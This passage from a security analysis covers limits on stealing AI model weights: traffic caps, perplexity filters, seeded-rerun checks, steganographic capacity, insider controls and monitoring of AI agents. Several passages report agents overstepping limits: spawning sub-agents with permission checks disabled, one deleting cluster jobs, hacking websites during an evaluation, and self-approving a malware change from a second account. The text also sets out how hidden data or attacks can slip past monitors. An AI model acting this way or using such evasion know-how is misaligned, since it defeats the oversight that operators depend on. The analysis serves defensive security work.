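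Sarbakysh and Moskvin met several of these difficulties when they built a working limit for a different purpose. They wanted to cap the links between servers so that outsiders could verify that nobody was using the servers to train a large model. Text, image and video generation all stayed below their limit of 1 megabyte a second, although bursts from image generation reached 0.7 megabytes a second. Loading the model onto the servers went well over the limit, so even honest operators would need an exception or a separate route for it.

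Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and they judged traffic by five-minute averages, which smooth out short spikes. This smoothing matters less for a limit on total data, because a device that counts every byte will include any burst between two readings.

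## Checking whether outgoing text carries hidden data

A cap on outgoing data has to allow answers to customers, and a thief may be able to hide stolen weights in some of that traffic. The earlier examples assumed that 1 percent of the permitted traffic could carry stolen weights. A company can lower that share by checking the outgoing text for hidden data.

### Filtering out unnatural text

The simplest check relies on raw model weights looking like gibberish when written out as text. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes that a small language model read everything leaving the data centre and calculate its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and would be high for raw weights. The company could tolerate many false alarms, because even if it let 100 megabytes of flagged text through each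 day, a thief would need 20,000 days to get 2 terabytes of raw weights out.

A perplexity filter tests only whether text is plausible. Most questions have many plausible answers, so text can pass the filter and still carry data. One reader replied to Karvonen that compression is strictly better, because any text predictable enough to pass the filter is also predictable enough to compress, and a cap on compressed size is a hard limit. Another reply was that the filter reduces how much data each page can carry, especially if the attacker controls only some of the machines.

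### Rerunning the model with the same seed

In November 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a stricter check, which compares each answer with the one the model should have given. For each new token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers all come from a starting value called the seed, so rerunning the same model on the same question with the same seed should give the same answer.

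The check has four steps:

1. A server between the customers and the inference servers logs every question, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks logged answers at random and reruns them.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce that token with that seed.
4. It flags tokens that fall below a threshold, and security staff investigate if the flags form a worrying pattern.

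The verification server runs the logged answer through the model once and checks each token given the logged tokens before it. It does not write a new answer for comparison, because a single different token would change the rest of the text. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking the logged answer is 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it.

The sample can be small. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, 460 random answers have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, however many answers the company sends. If only one answer in a million carries stolen data, the sample has to be about 4.6 million, which is about 1 percent of the traffic for a service that sends 1 terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte messages. To catch the theft, the verification server also has to recognise that a sampled answer carries stolen data.

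### Why honest reruns differ

Bad answers are harder to recognise because honest reruns don't always match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling at once. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the software picks.

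Rinberg and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched when they reran a model with the same seed. The rate depends on how a company runs the model. They sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. At about 95 percent of the points on the map, only one next token ever appeared. The figure was 99.8 percent when they repeated the experiment with a small Llama model on their own computers.

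A mismatch is therefore only weak evidence of theft, and its strength depends on how close the two tokens were. Let Δ be the gap between the score of the token that the seed should have produced and the score of the token that the server sent. If σ is the assumed size of the numerical noise, the check scores the token as:

ln Φ(−Δ ÷ (σ√2))

A perfect match has a gap of zero and scores −0.69, the highest possible value. With σ set to 1 and a threshold of −5, the check accepts a token if the gap is less than about 3.5.

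Any threshold that tolerates legitimate variation in the text also gives an attacker some choice of which tokens to send. The number of hidden bits a position can carry is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the check would accept there, so a position with one acceptable token carries none and a position with two carries at most one bit. Adding up these limits across all positions gives the check's noise floor, which is the most data that could leave without being flagged, whatever method the attacker uses.

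Material accounting has the same structure:

| | Plutonium in a process | Text from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Stock according to the books | Token that the seed should produce |
| Observed | Measured stock | Token that the server sent |
| Honest variation | Measurement error | Rounding differences between runs |
| Alarm threshold | A multiple of the standard error | A minimum likelihood |

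Rerunning the model differs from taking a plutonium inventory in two ways. First, an inventory reveals a shortage however the plutonium left, while a rerun can only check text that the company has logged. Second, the noise in plutonium measurements comes from the instruments, which an independent team can replace, while some of the noise in text comes from the inference server, which the attacker may control.

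### How much could still get out

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. The likelihood score alone was not enough, because about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got the worst possible score. They therefore added a second test, which classifies a token below the threshold as "suspicious" if it is still among the model's top choices (the top eight or so in the main results) and "dangerous" if it is not.

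Together, the two tests could limit hidden data on Qwen3-30B-A3B to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could carry, with a false-positive rate below 0.01 percent. In the paper's theory, that rate is the share of honest responses that raise a flag, but in its experiments it is the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly classifies as dangerous. The 0.01 percent figure comes from the experiments, so it means fewer than one token in 10,000. At that rate, an honest answer of 500 tokens could have up to a 5 percent chance of containing a false flag. A company that reran 50,000 such answers a day could get 2,500 false flags, far too many to treat each one as a theft.

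For a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day, 0.5 percent is 5 gigabytes. A thief who could have taken a 1-terabyte model in one day would need at least 200 days. But if the thief compressed the file 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a much smaller model, only 62.5 gigabytes would have to leave, and the theft would take 12.5 days. With a 0.02 chance of detection per day, the thief's chance of success would rise from 2 percent to 78 percent. A service that checks its outgoing text still needs a low cap.

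The 0.5 percent is a worst case, however. It assumes that the thief's accomplice has an exact copy of the model's token probabilities and that the attacker knows the seed. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much slower. They calculate a tighter limit for a company that keeps the seed secret from the accomplice and generates its random numbers in a particular way. In a simplified model where 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, that limit is about 0.02 bits per token. If each token is about four bytes of text, 1 terabyte of traffic could then carry at most 0.6 gigabytes of stolen data.

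These results may not hold for the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, has more than 90 times as many parameters as the biggest model tested. The check also performed slightly worse with prompts of several thousand tokens. The researchers tested only ordinary generation, one token at a time. Many companies instead use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large one accepts or rejects it. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more room to hide data.

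### Adding up evidence across answers

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) deliberately left open how a company should turn flagged tokens into an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) offers one solution. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the 2026 paper is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

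During an initial period when the company trusts its servers, staff measure how often normal answers contain a mismatch of a given size and set a cautious upper limit on that rate. The test then keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes after each new answer. Suppose the limit is 5 percent. At the test's most sensitive setting, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 10.5, and an answer without one halves it. If exactly 5 percent of answers have the mismatch, the average multiplier is 1, so normal answers don't tend to build up evidence. Seven versions of the test run at once, each for a different size of mismatch, and an alarm sounds when the average of their evidence values reaches 200.

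A mathematical result called Ville's inequality guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing for errors in the initial measurement, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the test runs. A cumulative-sum test on plutonium balances, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm.

The researchers tested this on four models, using streams of 250 answers, against attackers with and without the seed. An attacker without the seed cannot tell which token the verification server expects.

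| Model | Honest tokens that differ on a rerun | Honest answers with at least one difference | Attacker without the seed: typical number of answers before an alarm | Attacker with the seed, at the fastest rate tested: streams detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |

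None of the honest streams triggered an alarm. For comparison, a rule that sounds an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classifies as dangerous did so on at least 98 percent of honest streams and missed every attack by someone without the seed. The false alarms are unsurprising because 250 answers contain tens of thousands of tokens, so even a very low error rate per token will produce some flags.

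An attacker with the seed nearly always escaped detection on the two models whose honest reruns differ most (see the last column of the table). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A tiny rounding difference may have a larger effect in these models by changing which parameters they use, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to establish this.

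The fastest leak that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.03 bits per token. At four bytes of text per token, a thief using all of a daily flow of 1 terabyte of outgoing text could leak just under 1 gigabyte a day at that rate. Stealing 1 terabyte of weights would take almost three years, but a copy 16 times smaller would take about 66 days. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 17 answers of 500 tokens, so this kind of checking offers little protection for small secrets.

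Larger tests might catch some of these leaks. A busy service sends far more than 250 answers every second, and the researchers measured honest behaviour from only 125 answers per model. A mismatch that never appeared in so small a sample could still occur in up to 5.6 percent of honest answers, and the test has to allow for that. With 12,500 answers, the allowance would fall to 0.06 percent. But no amount of data will expose an attacker whose mismatches are exactly as frequent and as large as honest ones.

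Every attack in these experiments also began with the first answer. The test estimates the current rate of mismatches from all the answers so far, so months of traffic without hidden data would dilute the evidence of a leak that started later. The company could restart the test regularly, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

### Does the hidden share shrink over time?

A mathematical result from radio engineering suggests that a patient thief might face a harder problem than the 0.5 percent figure implies. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, considered someone who tries to send a radio signal weak enough to be hidden by random noise while a warden listens for any sign of a transmission.

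Over n time slots, the total energy of the noise varies by an amount proportional to √n. The warden will notice a signal that adds much more than that, so the signal's total energy must also stay roughly proportional to √n. Bash and colleagues proved that the sender can transmit an amount of data proportional to √n while the warden does hardly better than guessing. They also proved that if the amount grows faster than that, then over a long enough period either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the message or the receiver cannot read it reliably.

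This is the square-root law of covert communication. To hide twice as much data, the sender needs four times as much traffic, so the hidden share shrinks towards zero as traffic grows. In the plutonium balances, the most a thief can take while staying below a fixed level of suspicion also grows with √n.

The difference is enormous over a long theft. Suppose that 5 gigabytes can stay hidden in the first day's traffic:

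| | Constant share of traffic | Square-root law |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden after 100 days | 500 GB | 50 GB |
| Hidden after 400 days | 2,000 GB | 100 GB |
| Time to take 62.5 GB | 12.5 days | 156 days |
| Time to take 1 TB | 200 days | 40,000 days, or about 110 years |

The law describes only how the total grows, so the 5 gigabytes is an assumption. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) sets an upper bound on the constant that multiplies √n for a broad class of noise.

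The theorem requires random noise on both the receiver's channel and the warden's, and the sender and receiver must share a secret in advance. The sender must also know a minimum level for the warden's noise. The theorem assumes that the warden knows what the noise looks like without a message and when to listen, because a sender can hide more by transmitting at a time the warden doesn't know.

*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that the hidden share can stay constant under some conditions when messages are hidden in digital files. A similar square-root law holds when the sender doesn't know the exact statistical properties of the original material, but not when the sender knows them or can learn them from examples. With that knowledge, the sender can replace part of the original without changing its statistical pattern. On a radio channel, this would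 require control over the warden's source of noise. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions another exception, for some channels that carry information in the timing of messages.

A compromised inference server is close to the first exception. It holds the model, so the attacker knows the probability of every token, and it also produces some of the variation that the verification server has to tolerate. A company therefore cannot count on the square-root law. The bound from Rinberg and colleagues doesn't assume that law. It limits how much hidden data each token can carry, which allows the attacker the same share of the traffic every day, so 200 days is the safer planning figure. Adding up evidence across answers can reduce that share, but only for leaks that differ from honest behaviour.

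Reducing honest variation works against every attacker because it leaves less noise in which to hide data. Rinberg and colleagues point out that engineers can already make a model's output fully repeatable, so that honest variation could no longer explain a mismatch, but doing so slows generation or increases computing by about 60 percent.

### What the company has to trust

These limits hold only if several parts of the system are beyond the attacker's control.

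- **The verification server.** It must run the correct model and software. It also holds a copy of the weights, so the company has to stop it from becoming another way out, for example by letting it send nothing except its verdicts. It can be slow and isolated, and independent teams can each run their own.
- **The logs.** Every answer that leaves must appear in the log exactly as the customer received it. Cryptographic fingerprints can reveal later changes to the log, but they cannot reveal an answer that never went into it.
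- **The choice of sample.** An attacker who can predict which answers the verification server will rerun can keep those answers clean.
- **The seed.** If the attacker can choose or influence the random numbers, an answer can match its rerun perfectly and still carry data. The company should therefore generate the seeds on a trusted machine and not let customers set them.
- **The period of honest traffic.** The 2026 test compares later answers with earlier ones. If someone had already compromised the servers during that earlier period, the test would treat the leak as normal. It also needs a new baseline when customers' prompts or the software change substantially.

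The analysis also assumes that data can leave only through the text of answers. Reruns check the words of an answer but not the timing of its delivery, so the company has to control timing separately. Reruns also don't cover routes that bypass the inference server, such as backups, portable drives and developers' accounts.

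## Insiders with authorised access to weights

Traffic caps and checks on outgoing text are designed to stop a thief who has to get the weights out through the servers that answer customers. Some engineers have easier routes because they are authorised to copy new models onto inference servers, make backups and load weights for experiments. A company cannot keep these people away from the weights, so it has to limit what any of them can do alone and make sure that somebody else can find out what they did.

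### A year of uploads at Google

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI technology. The documents contained trade secrets, not model weights, but the case is an example of slow digital theft by an employee of an AI developer. Prosecutors said that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to a personal computer before resigning, according to Particle.news' *Jury Convicts Ex-Google Engineer of Economic Espionage for Stealing AI Secrets*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took hundreds of documents to build a startup in China.

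The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out part of that verdict on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the trade secret convictions but acquitted Ding of espionage. The evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

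Ding took about 40 pages a week on average and had all of them on a personal computer before resigning. Google's safeguards therefore did not stop the theft in time, even though Ding was disorganised and the theft lasted about a year.

Ding could not have taken model weights in the same way, because they are much bigger. At 3 kilobytes of plain text per page, 2,000 pages take up 6 megabytes, and the Kimi K3 file is 260,000 times larger. Even if every page were a one-megabyte image, the pages would total 2 gigabytes, or about 0.1 percent of that file. A daily limit of 10 gigabytes on outgoing data would not have slowed Ding, but it would slow someone stealing weights unless they had permission to move them by a faster route.

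### Five controls and their nuclear counterparts

Most of the controls that apply to such a person have a close equivalent in a nuclear plant.

| Control | Nuclear counterpart | Theft it suits best | When it can reveal the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies, with a register | List of containers, checked by inventory | Either kind, if the thief stores a copy inside the company | At the next search of the company's storage |
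| Approval by a second person | Two-person rule | Abrupt | Before access begins |
| Short-lived access | Rules on who may enter a vault and when | Slow, by an intruder using an employee's account | When the intruder tries to renew access |
| Logs kept by a separate team | Accounting records that guards cannot alter | Slow | At the next review, perhaps months later |
| Control of storage media | Searches and radiation detectors at the exits | Abrupt | As the thief leaves |

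A register records where each copy of the weights is, why it exists, who is responsible for it and when staff should delete it. To find unauthorised copies, staff have to search the storage systems and compare what they find with the register. Checking the listed items, as a nuclear plant does, would miss these copies because they are not on the register.

How soon a company finds an insider's copy of the weights depends on how often it searches. If it searches a random quarter of its storage each week, it has a 68 percent chance of finding a copy that stays there for four weeks, but at most a 25 percent chance of finding one that stays for only a few days.

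Keeping fewer copies lowers the chance of theft even if nobody searches. Suppose each copy has a 0.5 percent chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 10 percent with 20 copies and 63 percent with 200. Companies can also reduce the number of people who handle copies. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its October 2024 plans to give researchers tools that work "without direct access to model weights".

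### Approval by a second person

Under the nuclear two-person rule, both people are present throughout the work. In a computer system, the second person usually only approves the request and does not watch what the colleague does next. Requiring approval can stop an abrupt theft by someone who has no good reason to ask for access. It is much weaker against protracted theft by someone whose job involves the weights, because that person has a good reason for every request, and an approver who accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

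Evidence from a similar task suggests that approvers do become careless. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its employees usually had to approve commands written by its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, unless they had allowed that type of command in advance. These reviews appeared weak even against simple deception. The company explained that people stopped being careful because almost none of the reviews turned up anything malicious. Most users also let the agent change code without asking. An employee who approves a colleague's requests, nearly all of them honest, could easily become careless in the same way.

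The approval also has to come from a different person, not just a different account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One AI agent submitted a change containing hidden malware to a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Anthropic requires staff to log in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for one person to take over a colleague's account and approve their own request.

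### Access that expires

Anthropic also requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. How much this helps depends on how fast data can leave. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could move about 0.4 gigabytes in an hour and would need more than 3,700 sessions to copy Kimi K3. At 1 terabyte a day, 38 sessions would be enough.

Unlike an intruder who has stolen one session but lacks the physical key, an employee can start another session, because renewing access is a normal part of the job.

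With employees, short-lived access is more useful for finding the culprit. Suppose 200 people have permanent access and investigators know only when someone made an illicit copy. All 200 are suspects. If each person instead has access for four hours a week, and these periods are spread evenly over the week, only about five people have access at any moment. Narrowing the suspects this way addresses a weakness of nuclear accounting, which may show that material is missing without showing who took it.

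### Logs that the insider cannot change

Copying weights does not remove them, so a log entry may be the only evidence of the theft. The people who work with the weights should not control the logs, just as a nuclear plant's record keeper should not be the only person who checks the records. A company can send every entry immediately to a system run by a separate team. Each entry can also contain a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so that if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

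An incident at Anthropic shows the risk of using one setting to control both a safeguard and its records. According to ai.rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's filters for dangerous biology questions blocked nothing sent by the outside workers who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

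In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs from the cluster. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm it without a record. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and they might never have known if the agent had copied a file instead.

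Reviewers can also find a problem in logs long after it begins. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when it carried out a large review after trouble at OpenAI. The records made the review possible, but it came too late to prevent the access or the hacking.

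The delay before discovery can matter far more than the speed of the response. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors could only use the models and did not obtain any weights. But someone copying weights at 10 gigabytes a day would have taken 140 gigabytes in those two weeks and 0.6 gigabytes during the response.

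A company also has to keep its records long enough. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because it has caught some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. For employees' access to weights, 30 days would be too short, because the records would never cover more than a fifth of a 156-day theft of Kimi K3. A running total for each person easily solves this problem, because the company can keep the total after deleting the detailed records.

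### Drives and other storage media

An insider can carry all the weights out of a building at once on a portable drive, however slow the network is. The nuclear equivalent is carrying out plutonium in a bag, which a radiation detector can sense. Nothing about the outside of a drive shows what is on it, so guards have to look for the drive itself.

Guards' chance of finding a drive does not depend on how much data it holds, so a thief does best to take everything in one trip. Theft by drive is therefore abrupt, and path models work reasonably well for abrupt theft. A guard who finds the drive at the exit has stopped the theft in time, unless the thief has also sent a copy elsewhere.

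A drive is also a physical item, so staff can notice that it is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. If staff sign company drives in and out, an inventory will show that one is gone. Computers that hold weights can be set to reject unregistered drives.

### What Anthropic says it covers

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten "notable security controls" for weights. Four of them would restrict an employee who has permission to use the weights:

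- limits on how fast data can leave
- approval by a second employee
- a technical block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's protected area
- central logs with automated detection of unusual activity

The other six measures do more against outsiders, because an employee at work already has the right key, device and location. These measures are hourly logins, physical security keys, a list of approved software for employees' devices, a rule that only company-managed devices can connect to systems with weights, network separation, and rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

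The list does not mention portable drives or a register of copies. Anthropic may still restrict such drives and keep a register, because the list covers only notable controls and Anthropic includes physical attacks among the six types of attack it considers.

The exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" matters more than any gap in the list. Anthropic defines this group by access rather than skill, so a thief as disorganised as Ding would count as sophisticated if they could request access to systems that process the weights. Replacing permanent access with temporary access makes theft harder, but Anthropic's protection still does not cover theft by people who can request that access.

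Until May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, explicitly placed only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope, according to the policy's change log. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

The weights have since become a more attractive target. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview repeats the ten controls and the exclusion, as does its August 2026 risk report, according to ai.rud.is's summary. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report's statement that Anthropic had no plans to release one of its strongest models. Outsiders have fewer ways to reach a model that customers cannot use, so insiders probably make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

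The August report discloses that the controls have weaknesses. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version, along with any indication of which controls they applied to. In February it had visibly removed a note on only one control, approval by a second employee. The difference could mean that Anthropic found more problems, or only that it described them more fully.

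Anthropic also said in August that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet protect weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It expects the problem to get harder as it uses more data centres with uneven security and as attackers become more capable. Blocking other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive.

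Anthropic has a goal it calls "eyes on everything", quoted by thezvi, to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". It plans to complete this by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research, but thezvi thinks the company is not close to completing all of its goals for that point.

### Who is an insider at a cloud provider

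Anthropic's exclusion covers more people if employees of other companies can be insiders too. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this in late 2025, when Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in hosting Claude. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". Habryka argued that an executive at one of the three cloud companies could order such a team to steal the weights, with almost unlimited physical access to the servers. He concluded that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, since it probably could not stop the theft.

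Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere and had made no exceptions. Another Anthropic employee said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because of the May 2025 change. On this reading, people at a cloud company could be insiders, which matched a definition of insider threats published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka had asked several people with some security background, and they all took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

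Habryka estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy would expect. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The two turned out to be counting different groups, because the employee meant people with permission to access the weights themselves, while the policy refers to "systems that process model weights", which many more people can reach. The employee could not explain the wording, even after asking colleagues, and promised to argue for a clearer version.

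They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Habryka saw about a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The Anthropic employee doubted that executives would support an attempt, at least until AI became far more capable. Another commenter argued that being near a server does not give a technician access to what is on it. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and outside security reviewers found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper on the subject recommends measures that most data centres lack.

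The IAEA defines insiders at least as broadly as Anthropic's policy does, but the agency wants nuclear facilities to protect themselves against everyone its definition covers, so a broader definition leads to more protection. Anthropic's protections against theft exclude insiders with access, so defining that group more broadly reduces the number of people they cover.

Excluding insiders also weakens protection against outsiders. One commenter pointed out that hackers typically break into an employee's account and use its access. Controls that cannot stop the employee may not stop a criminal group using that employee's account, even though Anthropic promises protection against such groups in its policy.

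### Fifty false alarms a week

If access controls fail, a company may still notice unusual behaviour, such as someone opening unfamiliar files or copying more data than usual. But almost everyone it monitors is honest. With 5,000 staff and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per person per week, it would get about 50 false alarms a week, or 2,600 a year.

If one of the 5,000 is a thief and the monitor has a 20 percent chance of flagging this person in any week, only about one alarm in 250 concerns the thief. Investigating every alarm thoroughly would take a great deal of work and put hundreds of innocent people under suspicion.

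A monitor has many chances to detect a slow thief, so the company could wait until the same person has caused several alarms before acting. The table assumes that alarms are independent and that the thief copies 10 gigabytes every day.

| Alarms needed before an investigation | Average time until the thief reaches that number | Data taken by then | Innocent people who reach it in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
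| 1 | 5 weeks | 0.35 TB | 245 |
| 3 | 15 weeks | 1.05 TB | 2 |
| 5 | 25 weeks | 1.75 TB | fewer than 1 |

If investigators waited for three alarms, they would have about three people to consider instead of hundreds. After five alarms they would almost certainly have the right person, but by then the thief has typically taken more data than the whole Kimi K3 file contains.

These figures are optimistic because some innocent people have unusual jobs that set off alarms repeatedly rather than at random. If 50 of the 5,000 look suspicious 20 percent of the time, the monitor cannot distinguish them from the thief, however long it runs. Engineers who move weights between systems are likely to be among those 50.

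Monitoring fewer people helps more than waiting. If 100 people can reach the weights and the company monitors only them, it gets about one false alarm a week, and about one alarm in six concerns the thief. If 3,000 people can reach them, as in Habryka's higher estimate, it gets 30 false alarms a week. Many of the 3,000 would work for other companies, where Anthropic may be unable to monitor them.

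Decoys produce even fewer false alarms. Anthropic's 2024 plans include fake model weights that set off an alarm when someone opens them. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open them, so staff can take every alarm seriously. A decoy is less likely to catch an engineer who already works with the real weights.

### Tests of monitors on AI agents

Anthropic has published much more about how it monitors its AI agents than about how it monitors its employees. The agents do similar work on the same systems, and monitoring them has the same problem with false alarms. In February 2026 an AI supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model removed common types of false alarm, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts a week.

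Filtering the flags that monitors raise saves time but discards some real attacks. In Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the two main monitors flagged about 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic, and a second stage discarded 95 percent of the flags from one of them. When staff added five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four. By August the filtering had cut false alarms about 185-fold, according to thezvi, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real attacks.

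Harmless activity around an attack makes the attack harder to detect, which suggests that slow leaks may be harder to catch. Anthropic tested a monitor on transcripts from a difficult benchmark, then added long stretches of harmless work.

| What the monitor read | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| The attack transcript alone | 87% |
| With 200,000 tokens of harmless work before it | 63% |
| With 200,000 tokens of harmless work before and after it | 32% |

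Anthropic considers the last test less realistic, because in practice the monitor runs many times during a transcript. The equivalent for an employee who steals for a few minutes a day is to check short periods of activity separately and combine the results, instead of judging a whole month at once.

The average results also hide how poorly the monitors perform against some strategies. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways past the monitors. The monitors caught 14 of 15 attacks devised by an AI model but almost none that used the best human strategy. Repeating the check every day for a year does little to catch an insider who knows such a strategy.

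Monitors also miss anything in the traffic they do not check. In August, Anthropic was checking 25 percent of potentially high-impact actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other traffic. All the incidents that led it to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models occurred in the traffic it checked at 0.2 percent. A monitor that checks 0.2 percent of traffic has a 27 percent chance of checking at least one of 156 daily thefts. At 25 percent, it would have a 90 percent chance of checking at least one of the first eight.

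Some activity was not monitored at all, including any step in which an agent used no tools. Thezvi objects that an AI system could learn which activities are not monitored, and proposes giving every output a small random chance of review. An employee could learn the same thing. A 1 percent chance of review would do little against an abrupt theft, but with one theft a day for 156 days, it would give a 79 percent chance of checking at least one.
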